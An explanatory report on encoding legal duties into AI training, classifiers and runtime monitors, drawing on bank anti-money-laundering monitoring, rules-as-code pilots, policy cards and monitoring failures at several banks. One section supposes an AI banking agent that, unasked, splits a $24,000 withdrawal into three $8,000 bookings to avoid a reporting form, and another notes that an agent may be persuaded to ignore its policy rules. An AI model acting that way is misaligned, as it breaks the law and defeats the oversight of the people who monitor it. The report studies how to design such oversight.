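# Building legal obligations into AI training, classifiers and runtime monitors: the evidence from automated financial compliance

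## Compliance monitoring in banks and the places a rule can sit in an AI system

Compliance monitoring means checking an organisation's activity against the laws that bind it. Banks have automated much of this work, especially for money laundering, which means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look lawful. Governments require banks to check customers' payments for signs of it and report what they find. Large banks handle too many payments for staff to review them all, so software checks them first. The industry calls the whole process transaction monitoring. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now have a similar problem, because their systems answer customers and increasingly act for them, and legal rules apply to the results. A developer can try to build a rule into a system through training, through a classifier that scores text, or through a runtime monitor,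 which is software that watches the system while it runs. Banks have used software of this general kind for decades, and their experience is one of the longest records of what happens when software is used to meet a legal duty.

Bank rules are similar across countries because most governments follow the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. It asks banks to check that a customer's transactions fit what the bank knows about that customer, and to report to a government office when they suspect that funds come from crime. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, points out that monitoring is a test of consistency while reporting is a test of suspicion, a word the standards leave open to broad and narrow readings. In practice, most banks' software looks for supposed patterns of crime, and only some of it compares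 customers' transactions with their past behavior.

### One cash deposit

Suppose a café owner pays $9,400 in cash into her business account at a US bank. The teller counts the notes, and the bank's payments system records the amount, the account and the time. The teller need not do anything more. Most monitoring platforms receive their data later, in batches. Redhead found that these batches run daily, weekly or monthly, so the money may have left the account before the platform checks the record against any rule.

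One check only requires adding up a customer's cash transactions. US banks must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when the total exceeds $10,000 in a day. The café owner's $9,400 did not require a report, but another $700 that afternoon would have, even if the money was legitimate.

The bank then checks the deposit against its scenarios. A scenario is one detection rule with its thresholds and time window, and banks often set different thresholds for different groups of customers. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, gives typical examples. (The FFIEC is the council of federal agencies that examine banks, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.) One filter lists cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another looks for smaller amounts, such as $3,000, that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. Some systems also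 compare a customer with her own history or with similar businesses. The manual warns that history alone can mislead. A check-cashing shop that has always deposited large sums of cash will look consistent, even though such a shop would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers.

The café's $9,400 falls inside the $7,000 to $10,000 band, so the platform raises an alert, which adds a case to a queue for review. Redhead found that three tiers of analysts work through this queue in the largest banks. Junior staff, often abroad, close the obvious false alarms. A middle tier checks whether there are real grounds for concern, and a small group of experienced investigators with access to more data handles the remaining cases. An analyst reviewing the café's case would open the file in which the owner described her business. If she expected to bank about $9,000 in cash a week, the analyst would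 close the case, as happens with most cases. The analyst would pass it to the next tier if she expected only $2,000 and the account showed four deposits just under $10,000 in a fortnight.

One person or a committee makes the final decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank must file on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money may be linked to crime, that someone designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. It does not have to establish which crime, if any, took place. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under FFIEC guidance, that period starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the software raises the alert. Redhead reports that Australia and Russia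 allow three days. The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a report.

The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects such reports and passes them to the police. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, it received 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs that year, and 464 agencies can search them. Most of these reports are used only if somebody looks them up. Only a minority of the US tax authority's criminal investigations begin with a filed report, but for most investigations the database holds at least one report on the main subject. The café owner's SAR may therefore never matter, or it may matter years later when a tax investigator searches for her name.

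### A fixed line and a judgement

The two reports rest on different kinds of duty. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash in 1972 and had not adjusted it for inflation when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). A duty to report cash above a fixed amount is easy to program and enforce because anyone with the records can add up the day's cash and see whether the bank owed a report.

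Criminals can also work out which deposits a fixed threshold will catch. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) describes how launderers broke large deposits into smaller ones below the threshold, a practice called structuring. It traces the introduction of the SAR in 1996 to this weakness of fixed rules, but adds that the cash rule still did some good because it made laundering more cumbersome.

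FinCEN gave wider reasons in its Federal Register proposal (1995). It called the traditional reliance on currency reports "neither adequate nor cost effective", though it also observed that criminals now found it far harder to pass large amounts of cash into banks unnoticed. One problem was coverage, since getting cash into a bank is at most the first stage of laundering, many large cash deposits are innocent, and many criminal transfers involve no cash. A fixed reporting threshold also makes no use of what bank staff know, and FinCEN argued that they are more likely than officials to recognize when a transaction makes no commercial sense.

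Before 1996, banks reported suspicions through several channels. They could tick a "suspicious" box on the CTR form or send copies of a criminal referral form to their regulator and several police agencies, and some telephoned. Banks that were unsure which channel to use often used all of them. A 1992 law gave the Treasury power to require reports of any suspicious transaction, whether or not it involved cash. The SAR then replaced the older channels with one form and one database.

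It did not supply a definition as precise as the $10,000 threshold. Takáts argues that the vagueness was deliberate, so that launderers would have no simple rule to avoid and banks would have to keep learning how laundering works. Some banks objected, and FinCEN's final rule, *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996), responds to commenters who did not want to report transactions that nobody could definitively link to wrongdoing. FinCEN kept the requirement, reasoning that laundering consists of apparently lawful steps, such as opening accounts and wiring funds, and that a skilled launderer spreads them over several banks so that no bank sees them all. It did agree to a minimum amount, which is the source of the $5,000 threshold. The duty to use judgement therefore also has a fixed threshold, though a bank may still report smaller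 sums voluntarily.

Supervisors give banks latitude in deciding whether to file a SAR, but not in adding up a day's cash. The FFIEC manual calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for making it. If the bank followed its process and chose not to file, examiners should not criticise it unless the failure to file is significant or shows bad faith.

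The café deposit shows how the duties depend on each other. At $9,400 no CTR is due, but the analyst notices the deposit because it is so close to $10,000. The fixed threshold led people to evade it by keeping deposits just below it, and banks can report that pattern in a SAR. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds for CTRs and SARs, and may take into account how long a bank has known the customer. A computer could assess the length of that relationship without human judgement, since it can count years as easily as dollars.

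### Three places for a rule

Suppose the bank gives its customers an AI agent, a language model that reads their messages, looks up their accounts, sends payments and books cash withdrawals at branches. A customer who wants $24,000 in cash asks the agent to book three withdrawals of $8,000 on different days so that the bank will not have to file a report. This is structuring, which US law forbids. The bank, or the company that built the model, can put a rule against helping her in any of three places.

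A developer can put the rule into the training objective, the quantity that a model is adjusted to increase or decrease during training. The developer collects or invents many requests to which the rule applies, has people or another model grade the agent's responses, and adjusts the agent so that responses with good grades become more likely. The rule is then spread over the numbers that make up the model. There is no threshold to look up and no log entry when the rule takes effect, so the developer has to test the agent's behaviour to find out whether it learned the rule. But training can affect what the agent sets out to do, including in situations that nobody wrote a filter for. Law-following AI, meaning an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones, relies heavily on training.

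A classifier is a separate model that scores a text for how likely it is to fall in a forbidden category. Here it would read the customer's message before the agent does, and the words "so that the bank will not have to file a report" should score high. If she leaves those words out, the message is an ordinary request for cash and gives the classifier little evidence. A classifier can also read the agent's draft replies, which is useful to banks because the secrecy rule covers even the fact that no SAR exists. When a customer asks whether the bank has reported her, both "yes" and "no" are wrong answers, and a classifier could flag either before it reaches her. The classifier only produces a score, so other software has to hold the text back.

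Software that does so is a guardrail, a runtime monitor that can block or change what goes into an AI system or what comes out of it. In this example, a guardrail would be most useful between the agent and the bank's booking system. When the agent tries to book a withdrawal, the guardrail reads the customer, the amount and the date, adds up the customer's other bookings, and then allows the request, refuses it or holds it for an employee. It doesn't need access to the conversation, and unlike most bank monitoring, it acts before the money moves. Three withdrawals of $8,000 in a week would match a scenario much like the one that caught the café's deposit. The guardrail would also face the same difficulty as the café analyst, because some customers do owe a builder three payments of $8,000.

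The choice among these places depends partly on whether a rule sets a fixed line or requires judgement. A daily total belongs in a guardrail, where a few lines of code can compute it exactly, rather than in a language model trained to approximate it. Whether a request has a reasonable explanation depends on context, so that kind of rule needs a trained model, either the agent or a classifier. A developer can use all three places at once, and the structuring rule probably needs all three because the evidence lies partly in what the customer writes and partly in what the agent books.

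### Watching the user and watching the model

In the example so far, the customer is the wrongdoer and the agent is her tool. In a second version, she asks only for $24,000 in cash as quickly as possible. The agent has found that withdrawals above $10,000 trigger a form and take longer, so it books three withdrawals of $8,000, though nobody asked it to break a rule. The booking system holds the same three entries in both versions.

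A classifier on the customer's message finds nothing this time because the message is innocent, and a classifier on the reply may find nothing if the reply only gives the dates. The violation lies in the agent's steps, so a monitor needs the event trace, the ordered record of what the agent read, said and did. The bank can refuse the request, file a SAR or close the account when a customer tries to misuse the agent, but these measures don't help when the agent splits withdrawals by itself. Somebody then has to correct or restrict the agent.

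Banks also distinguish between customers and their own staff. The SAR rules require them to report criminal abuse by insiders in any amount, but suspicious transactions by customers only from $5,000. Redhead likewise treats employee surveillance as a different activity from transaction monitoring. Most of the financial evidence therefore concerns outsiders who misuse a service. It applies most directly to AI users and needs more caution when applied to an AI agent, whose position is closer to a bank clerk's.

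### How an AI developer's position differs from a bank's

A bank can question its customers, report them or turn them away, but it cannot alter what they want. An AI developer builds the system it monitors, so when a monitor catches the agent splitting a withdrawal, the developer can use that finding to train a version that does so less often. Banking has no real counterpart to this feedback.

The developer can also replay a case a thousand times, changing the amount or removing the mention of delay, to see which detail leads the agent to split the withdrawal. When banks run new scenarios over old transactions to see how many alerts would result, they rerun only the monitor. The customers' behaviour is already fixed in the records, so the bank cannot find out what the café owner would have done under a different threshold.

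Banks and AI developers differ most in how well they can establish the truth about each case. A bank that files a SAR has no duty to confirm the crime, and it seldom hears what became of the report. FinCEN accepted in 1995 that no reporting system could work unless information also flowed back from the government, but a quarter of a century later Redhead still found feedback from police and intelligence units to be limited. Banks therefore tune their scenarios largely without knowing which customers were guilty. An AI developer can write test cases with known answers and check in the event trace whether the agent made the forbidden booking.

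This advantage is much smaller when the target is the user. The developer can establish that the agent booked three withdrawals, but it is no better placed than the bank to tell whether the customer was hiding drug money or paying a builder. Some companies that run agents also lack the developer's powers. A bank that rents a model from an AI company can put classifiers and guardrails around it and replay its own test cases, but it may be unable to retrain the model and would have to ask the supplier to do it.

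## Translating legal text into executable rules

The US duty to report cash above $10,000 looks easy to turn into a machine-executable rule, meaning a legal rule in the form of code that a computer can apply directly to data. It comes down to a sum and a comparison. The regulation on adding up several transactions, available online as eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, has only two short paragraphs. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they come to more than $10,000 of cash in, or of cash out, during one business day. A programmer's first draft might look like this:

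```
for each person P and each business day D:
    cash_in  = all cash deposited on D by P or on behalf of P
    cash_out = all cash withdrawn on D by P or on behalf of P
    if cash_in > 10,000 or cash_out > 10,000:
        file a CTR
```

Parts of the translation are easy. A total of exactly $10,000 needs no report, because the regulation applies only above that amount. Deposits and withdrawals are totaled separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 doesn't trigger a report. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank. If the Treasury raises the threshold, a programmer will have to change one number. The Treasury's other idea, taking account of how long a bank has known the customer, would take more work. The program would need a start date for each relationship, and somebody would have to decide whether that date resets when a café owner incorporates her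 business or when one bank buys another.

A bank's business day can differ from the calendar day. The bank must treat deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday as received on the next business day. Deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday therefore add up to a reportable $11,000, while deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday are counted separately. The form instructions in FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Currency Transaction Report (BSA-CTR)* tie a bank's business day to its posting schedule, so a deposit made at 5 p.m. on Tuesday may count toward Tuesday at one bank and Wednesday at another. Casinos also need rules for what counts as new cash. A gambler who bets the same banknotes again without leaving the table has not brought in new cash, but if she raises her bet, the increase counts.

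### Who counts as the person

The draft's phrase "by P or on behalf of P" combines two kinds of transaction that the regulation may require a bank to total separately. Suppose a man deposits $6,000 for his employer, and on the same day his wife deposits $5,000 into his account. Under the draft, the bank adds the two deposits, since one is by him and the other is on his behalf, and files a report on $11,000. But FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) describes two separate tests, one for transactions that the same person conducts and one for transactions on the same person's behalf. On that reading, he deposited $6,000 and his wife deposited $5,000 on his behalf. Neither total exceeds $10,000, so the bank doesn't have to file a report. The regulation's wording fits both readings, so a programmer who had only the regulation could reasonably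 write either rule.

Grouping deposits by account can also miss transactions that must be reported. In one of FinCEN's examples, a man puts $5,000 into his own account and later that day puts $6,000 into his employer's. If the bank knows that the same man made both deposits, it must file a report and list both parties for whom he acted. A program can add these deposits together only if the teller recorded who brought the cash, because the account records alone do not show this.

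Companies are harder still. Suppose the café owner also owns a bakery, and on the day she deposits $9,400 from the café, an employee deposits $3,000 from the bakery. If each business is its own company, FinCEN presumes they are separate persons, and no report is due. The bank can overturn that presumption using what it learns in the ordinary course of business. If the two companies share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's bills or the owner's private expenses, the bank may conclude they do not operate independently. It should then add their cash together from that point on, and the $12,400 would need a report. FinCEN gives no formula for this decision, writing that there are "no universal rules applicable to any situation".

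A programmer could substitute a formula anyway, for example by merging all companies that have the same owner and the same address. That would wrongly merge two independent shops that rent space in one building, and it would miss a café and a bakery across town from each other that pay each other's bills. Or she could add a field to the customer record showing which companies belong together, and let staff fill it in. This follows the guidance much more closely, but it leaves the legal decision to a person and only the arithmetic to the code, which keeps applying that decision until somebody notices that the businesses have changed.

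### What the bank knows

The duty also depends on what the bank knows, which is an unusual condition to encode in a program. Two tellers in different branches may each take $6,000 from the same man without either learning the total. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) treats whatever an existing computer system at the bank can aggregate as knowledge. The casino regulation is more explicit than the bank regulation. According to the text on FindLaw, a casino has knowledge if any employee has it in the course of the job, including from examining logs, disks, tapes or other machine-readable records.

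So a bank's duty depends partly on its software. If one bank's branches feed a single database and another bank's branches keep separate records, the first bank knows more in the legal sense and may have to file more reports on identical deposits. Taken alone, this would reward bad record-keeping. Supervisors limit the problem with a separate requirement in the FFIEC manual that management have systems or practices for combining cash transactions throughout the bank. In a ruling on deposits that arrive by armoured car, FinCEN likewise told a bank to have procedures for combining them with the same customer's other transactions.

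Knowledge can also determine who has to file. In another ruling, customers' cash had come in through several agents of one licensed firm. FinCEN decided that the firm, rather than the agents, had to file the report because the firm knew the total. A correct program running at a single agent would therefore have had nothing to report.

A better version of the draft would keep separate totals for the person who brings the cash and the person who benefits, assign each deposit to the bank's own business day, and look up the decisions staff had made about related companies. The program would still be short. Almost all the difficulty lies in deciding what the rule's words refer to and getting data that match.

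### Britain's attempt to publish rules as code

Each US bank makes these decisions for itself, and so does each firm that files regular returns with British financial supervisors. In a programme called Digital Regulatory Reporting, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England investigated whether somebody could make the decisions once and distribute them as code. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes instructions that must work for 50,000 firms and are often spread over many legal documents. It cites a European Commission estimate that running the reports accounts for about 1% of most firms' operating costs, and adds that building or changing a report tends to cost more than running it.

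The programme began with a two-week event in November 2017. Participants linked the written definition of one item in a regulatory return to a mock-up of a firm's computer system. When regulators changed the definition, the system returned different data. This showed that the idea could work for a small set of instructions. The regulators then ran a pilot with Barclays, Credit Suisse, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest and Santander from June to December 2018.

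The pilot team chose two rules that look as computable as the $10,000 threshold. Under the mortgage rule, no more than 15% of the mortgages a firm sells may exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. The other rule requires a bank to hold core capital equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Subject experts and engineers wrote these rules in JavaScript and loaded the code into the regulator's part of a shared ledger, which passed it to every firm the rule covered. Each firm's part then ran the code on synthetic data in a standard format. The regulator received the result, while the data stayed with the firm.

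The prototype worked for both rules, but the team could not identify an efficient way to produce the code, and none of the methods it considered had been shown to work at scale. Most firms already translate rules by hand, which is expensive, though doing it once would cost less than doing it at hundreds of firms. Many instructions were also too vague to translate directly, even where their drafters had meant them to be unambiguous, so a person had to add assumptions. The team concluded that regulators would have to change how they write rules.

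One alternative was to rewrite regulation in a domain-specific language, a small programming language structured like legal rules. The team built an early version, wrote parts of a regulation in it and generated code from them, but ran out of time before it could run that code in the prototype. Such languages are attractive because legal rules tend to have layers of exceptions. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from money-laundering compliance, in which a bank screens every transaction against sanctions lists, may use simpler procedures for low-risk customers below certain amounts, and must still make extra checks when a high-risk country is involved. In an ordinary program, the order of the "if" statements determines which exception applies, and a lawyer may struggle to check that order. Catala, a language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues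 designed for French tax and benefit law, lets programmers write a general rule and its exceptions separately, each beside the article it implements.

The data caused as much trouble as the rules. The team first put the mortgage data into the format of the mortgage return, and soon saw that this would not scale, because every other return would need a format of its own. A shared format needs shared definitions, and each definition uses terms that need defining in turn. The team accepted that no definition could be completely unambiguous in theory and tried to make definitions good enough in practice by sorting the ways they go wrong:

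| Problem with a definition | What goes wrong | An illustration with "income" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | It covers something the drafter meant to leave out | A one-off inheritance counts as income |
| Exclusion | It leaves out something the drafter meant to cover | Regular overtime pay does not count |
| Base | It uses terms that nobody has defined | "Regular" pay has no stated period |
| Knowledge | The firm understands it but lacks the facts to apply it | The lender cannot tell whether a bonus will recur |

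Better drafting can fix the first three. The fourth is the café and bakery problem again, where the bank may understand what an independent business is but not know how those two businesses are run.

A second phase started in February 2019 and examined whether the approach made economic sense and would work for other products. The project work ended in July, and the team took until October to agree on its conclusions, according to the FCA's *Previous DRR Phases*. The regulators then planned to jointly review the legal implications of writing reporting instructions as code, as the Bank of England announced. They also hired PA Consulting to review the programme.

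PA Consulting advised against choosing a coding tool yet. In recommendations that the FCA published, it proposed focusing the next phase on a data dictionary that would define the rulebook's terms precisely and improve reporting even without automation. The consultants also wanted firms to keep generating their own reports, using open standards, and asked for a stronger case for the programme than savings for the industry. In the first half of 2020, the FCA and the Bank began working on data collection separately, citing different mandates and priorities. The Bank took many of the programme's ideas into a wider review of how it collects data, and the FCA turned to live tests of new reports. By then, the pilots had produced working prototypes but no system that firms used for real returns.

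Private firms have taken a different approach in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Members of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, agree on one reading of a reporting rule, and ISDA publishes it as code, also called Digital Regulatory Reporting. Firms can run the code or check their own systems against it. This avoids two of the British programme's difficulties. ISDA's members already had a common data model for describing derivatives trades, and no regulator has to vouch for the code, because each firm remains responsible for what it reports. The arrangement is close to what PA Consulting recommended, with shared standards and decentralised reporting. It doesn't guarantee that the agreed reading is right, and if the reading is wrong, many firms will make the same mistake at once.

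### When the code and the text disagree

Some gaps in a legal text are easy to close. If a regulation does not say when "night" begins, the regulator can specify an hour. But adding a detail would not have settled the meaning of "independent" businesses, which FinCEN left to the bank's assessment of all the facts and circumstances. Even when a word is familiar, how it applies to new cases can remain unsettled in advance. Lawyers call this open texture. A list of factors helps with cases that resemble past ones, but eventually someone will run two companies in a way the list does not cover.

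Coding an open-textured word means deciding some borderline cases in advance, usually without the facts that would have made the right answer clear. The rule that merges all companies with the same owner and address is an example. It is consistent, which staff in forty branches may not be. Whether that consistency is worth the errors depends on how much harm they do. An unnecessary cash report does little harm, but an error in a rule that led the bank to close accounts would do much more.

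Chaudhri and colleagues draw a similar line. They recommend executable code for requirements that are well specified, measurable and deterministic, meaning that the same facts always give the same answer. One of their examples is Project Mandala, in which the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm tested automatic checks on cross-border payments for requirements such as sanctions screening. Researchers have been encoding statutes since at least 1986, when Robert Kowalski's group in London turned parts of the British Nationality Act into logical rules. A lack of suitable programming languages is therefore probably not the main reason for the slow progress since then.

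At present, each British firm has to interpret the rules and is responsible for its mistakes. The FCA's pilot report notes that if a central body translated the rules into code for firms to run, it would be unclear what legal status the code had and who was responsible for errors in it. The pilot team also doubted that a single interpretation would always be appropriate, since some rules depend on a firm's situation.

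Chaudhri and colleagues would keep the natural-language text authoritative and treat code as a supporting document. Agencies could publish structured versions of their most important regulations without giving those versions the force of law. The eCFR is a modest precedent, since banks and their lawyers can consult it every day even though it is not the official legal edition of the regulations. Under this arrangement, programming errors would not change the law. But a bank that filed too few reports because of an error in the government's own code would still have broken the rule, and could be punished unless the government had promised not to punish firms that relied on the code.

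Giving the code priority over the legal text would protect the bank, but it would also turn every bug into law. Judges can recognise an error in a statute and ask what the legislature meant, which a program cannot do. For example, Chaudhri and colleagues cite a US Supreme Court case about a gambling statute that referred to tax-reporting provisions but cited a chapter on wagering taxes. A program written faithfully from that statute would look up the wrong chapter every time. The case for giving the text priority seems stronger, at least until a regulator is prepared to test its code as thoroughly as banks would need and to accept responsibility for the result.

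### Turning policy documents into prompts

The British pilot team also listed the option of having language software extract the rules from ordinary legal prose, but it lacked the resources to try this. Regulators would not have to change how they write, but the risk of mistranslation would remain. Language models have made this method cheap enough for almost any developer to attempt. They also let a developer skip the code by putting the rule into a prompt, the written instructions that a model receives, and asking the model to judge each case.

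In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built a pipeline of this kind for two company systems, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre. They used product requirements, design documents and prompts from the source code, so the test covered company policy, not legislation. A language model searches these documents for sentences that state a rule and labels each as describing an acceptable or unacceptable input or output. A second model checks the result. The system then attaches examples from the documents to each rule, giving the developer a structured list that can be traced to its sources.

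The next stage turns the list into two prompts, one for a classifier that reads users' messages and one for a classifier that reads the system's responses before they are sent. Each prompt contains the rules with examples of compliance and violation. Each classifier returns a label and a short justification, and ordinary software uses the label to allow the text, block it or raise an alert. Security engineers review the prompts before deployment. In the study, they asked for changes to both sets of prompts and deployed them after minimal edits.

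Kholkar and Ahuja tested the extraction step by comparing the models' rules with rules that security engineers had written. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for the human resources system and 19.4% for the security system. The next best, GPT-OSS 120B, found 17.8% and 5.6%. The models did worse at sorting the rules than at finding them. On rules about unacceptable inputs, o1 scored zero for both systems on F1, which combines how many rules a model finds with how many of its findings are correct. Rules about unacceptable inputs matter most for a guardrail because they describe the requests it should refuse.

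In the enforcement test, the classifiers labelled 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each system. GPT-4o correctly labelled 73% of inputs and 71% of outputs in human resources, and 70% and 68% in security. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, scored between 59% and 66%, and Gemma-1B scored between 32% and 42%. Multiplying these scores by the extraction scores would not give an overall success rate, because different models did the two jobs and engineers reviewed the prompts in between.

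Kholkar and Ahuja regard 70% accuracy as useful for a first line of defence, but that figure does not establish their claim that the system blocks a high percentage of malicious or non-compliant inputs. If half of the test inputs were violations, a classifier could reach 70% by catching nine violations in ten and blocking half of the legitimate requests, or by catching only half of the violations and letting nine legitimate requests in ten through. A bank would want to know which of these applied. The test sets were also small, and the prompts had been tuned more for GPT models than for the others.

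These models are now old. Chaudhri and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that recent models extract structured information from complex regulations much more reliably, but gave no figures for the improvement. A current model is unlikely to miss half of the rules in a design document. The low scores still matter for review, because an engineer can easily spot a wrong rule in a list of extracted rules but has to go back to the source documents to notice a missing one.

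The prompt does solve one problem that the British pilot could not. A programmer who codes a vague rule has to decide in advance what it means, whereas a prompt can repeat the vague words and leave the model to interpret them in each case. The drawback is that the model's assumptions are not written down where a lawyer could find them, as a programmer's would be, and they may differ between similar cases. In Kholkar and Ahuja's examples, the classifier should block a message containing a street address because it holds unanonymised personal data, but should allow a message containing an email address as "anonymised". Another company might well treat both as personal data. The engineers can settle this point by adding an example to the prompt, but they will have to do the same for each new point of interpretation.

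### Policy cards

A policy card instead makes the rule more explicit. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file in a fixed format that accompanies an AI agent and specifies what it may do. Each rule names an actor, an action, an object and a condition, followed by one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation to a person. The card also lists the applicable laws, the exceptions with their expiry times, the data the system must log and the person responsible for review. Compliance staff write the card, and a validator checks it before deployment. At runtime, the agent or a separate gateway consults the card before each action. Auditors can later replay the logs against the same version of the card.

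Mavračić's main example is an agent that makes payments for customers of a British bank. Three of its rules, slightly shortened, are as follows. The agent may pay up to £2,000 to a payee the customer has paid before, if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is sufficiently trusted and there is no sanctions match. It must escalate a payment if the risk score is 0.70 or more, the payment is the first to a new payee and is for £1,000 or more, or there is a problem such as a location mismatch or a possible match on a screening list. It must refuse if the customer has failed the identity checks, there is a definite sanctions match, or the account is flagged as belonging to a money mule, someone who moves criminal money for others.

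These rules are much easier to test than a paragraph of policy, and testing them reveals problems. The following payments come from a customer who has passed every check not mentioned in the table.

| Payment | Rules that apply |
| --- | --- |
| £500 to a known payee | Allow |
| £2,500 to a known payee | None of the three |
| £500 to a new payee | None of the three |
| £500 to a known payee, with a location mismatch | Both allow and escalate |

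Mavračić presents the three rules as a selection, so other rules in the card may cover the missing cases, and a gateway could be set to refuse anything that no rule allows. The gateway would also need an order of priority for the last payment. The validator's listed checks cover things such as required fields, dates in the right order and permitted effects, so a card could pass all of them and still leave a gap between two conditions. A developer could find such gaps by running many invented payments through the card, as with the four in the table. The stress tests with synthetic data that Mavračić recommends would serve this purpose.

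Mavračić shows that cards for banking, clinical triage and military planning fit the same format and pass the validator, but reports no compliance measurements and does not compare agents with and without a card. The effect of a card would probably depend heavily on whether a gateway or the agent itself applies the rules. A gateway that compares an amount with £2,000 will give the right answer every time it receives the right amount. An agent that reads the card as part of its instructions may misread a condition or be persuaded to ignore it.

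The format also moves the difficult judgements into the fields. "Risk score below 0.70" is precise, but another model has to produce the score, and the card does not determine what should count as risky. The same is true of the sanctions match and the money-mule flag. Like the bank's field for related companies, they let a simple rule use a judgement that a person or another system has already made. This division of work is sensible, provided people examine the judgement as closely as the rule.

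What the system reports when it finds a violation also matters. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose software that would inspect AI systems for breaches of AI law and repair them. They argue that a bare verdict of "non-compliant", or a single score, is of little use to whoever has to fix the problem. If training data break the European Union's AI Act, the software should at least identify the dataset and the provision. The paper proposes a benchmark but has no results yet. The same reporting requirement applies to prompts and policy cards. A card can log which of its rules produced a refusal. A prompt-based classifier can give a reason, but even a fluent one is weaker evidence of why it reached its decision than a logged rule number.

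A developer could combine these methods for the agent that books cash withdrawals. Ordinary code would add up the cash, with each decision about persons and business days written beside the regulation it comes from. A language model could collect evidence on whether the café and the bakery operate independently and cite the records it used, and a bank employee would make the final decision. All of this assumes that the rules receive reliable data about the agent's actions, including the amount, the date and the person on whose behalf it acted. Producing such data from what an agent reads and does is a separate problem.

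## What a monitor can and cannot see

A runtime monitor can apply its rules only to the records it receives. In several of the largest compliance failures in banking, the records never arrived or arrived with a wrong or missing label, so the rules had nothing to match.

### Data that never reached the rules

The biggest gap was at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the charges behind the bank's guilty plea, TD monitored only about 8% of its transactions and missed roughly $18.3 trillion of activity between January 2018 and April 2024. It left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries wages, benefits and bill payments. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* reports that the missed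 transactions made up 92% of the total by number but 74% by value, which means they were smaller than average.

Monitoring systems sort payments by transaction code, a label for the kind of payment, and each scenario covers certain codes. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that TD's system lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transfers. The bank had known about this gap since at least 2012, when employees proposed a scenario for these transfers and a senior manager rejected it.

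Commonwealth Bank of Australia's software missed reportable cash deposits because of a change made to fix a different problem. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit. In May 2012 the bank introduced machines that count cash deposits and credit them at once, and its software found the reportable ones by searching the machines' data for two codes, 5022 and 4013. According to the agreed facts in the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), an error message was appearing in online banking after cash deposits. In November 2012 the bank gave some of these deposits a new code, 5000, to remove the message, but nobody added that code to the search.

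Over nearly three years, the bank failed to report 53,506 deposits on time. These deposits were worth A$624.7 million and made up about 95% of the reportable deposits through the machines, according to Yates (2018) in *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre*, the judgment that imposed a A$700 million penalty for this and other failures.

NatWest's monitoring system received the records but misclassified them. Fowler Oldfield, a British gold dealer, paid about £264 million in cash into its NatWest accounts, although the bank had taken the company on with the understanding that the bank would handle none of its cash. In the sentencing remarks for *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*, Cockerill (2021) found that the system treated cash paid in at the bank's cash centres as cheques. For most of the relationship the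 system had no rules specific to cheques, and those it did have were looser than the rules for cash. A general rule for unusual activity still applied, but the deposits did not get the extra weight it gave to cash. The Independent reported that the error lasted from 2008 to March 2017 and affected about £165 million of Fowler Oldfield's payments.

A single wrong or empty field can have the same effect. In June 2023, about 7% of TD's outgoing international wires had "US" in the country field instead of their real destination, so scenarios for high-risk countries missed them. At Commonwealth Bank, a merger of two data systems left the account type blank for 778,370 accounts. The scenarios depended on whether an account was personal or commercial, so they did not always work for these accounts.

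Starling, a British app-based bank, had the right customer data, but its software compared the data with only a small part of the UK's list of people under financial sanctions. FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) found that from July 2017 to January 2023 the software checked individual customers against only the 39 of 3,088 listed people who had British citizenship or residence. At least one listed person opened an account. The FCA had warned Starling in March 2021 that it was screening only against people with known links to the UK, a limit the bank had accepted as a risk without much explanation.

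### Why the gaps stayed silent

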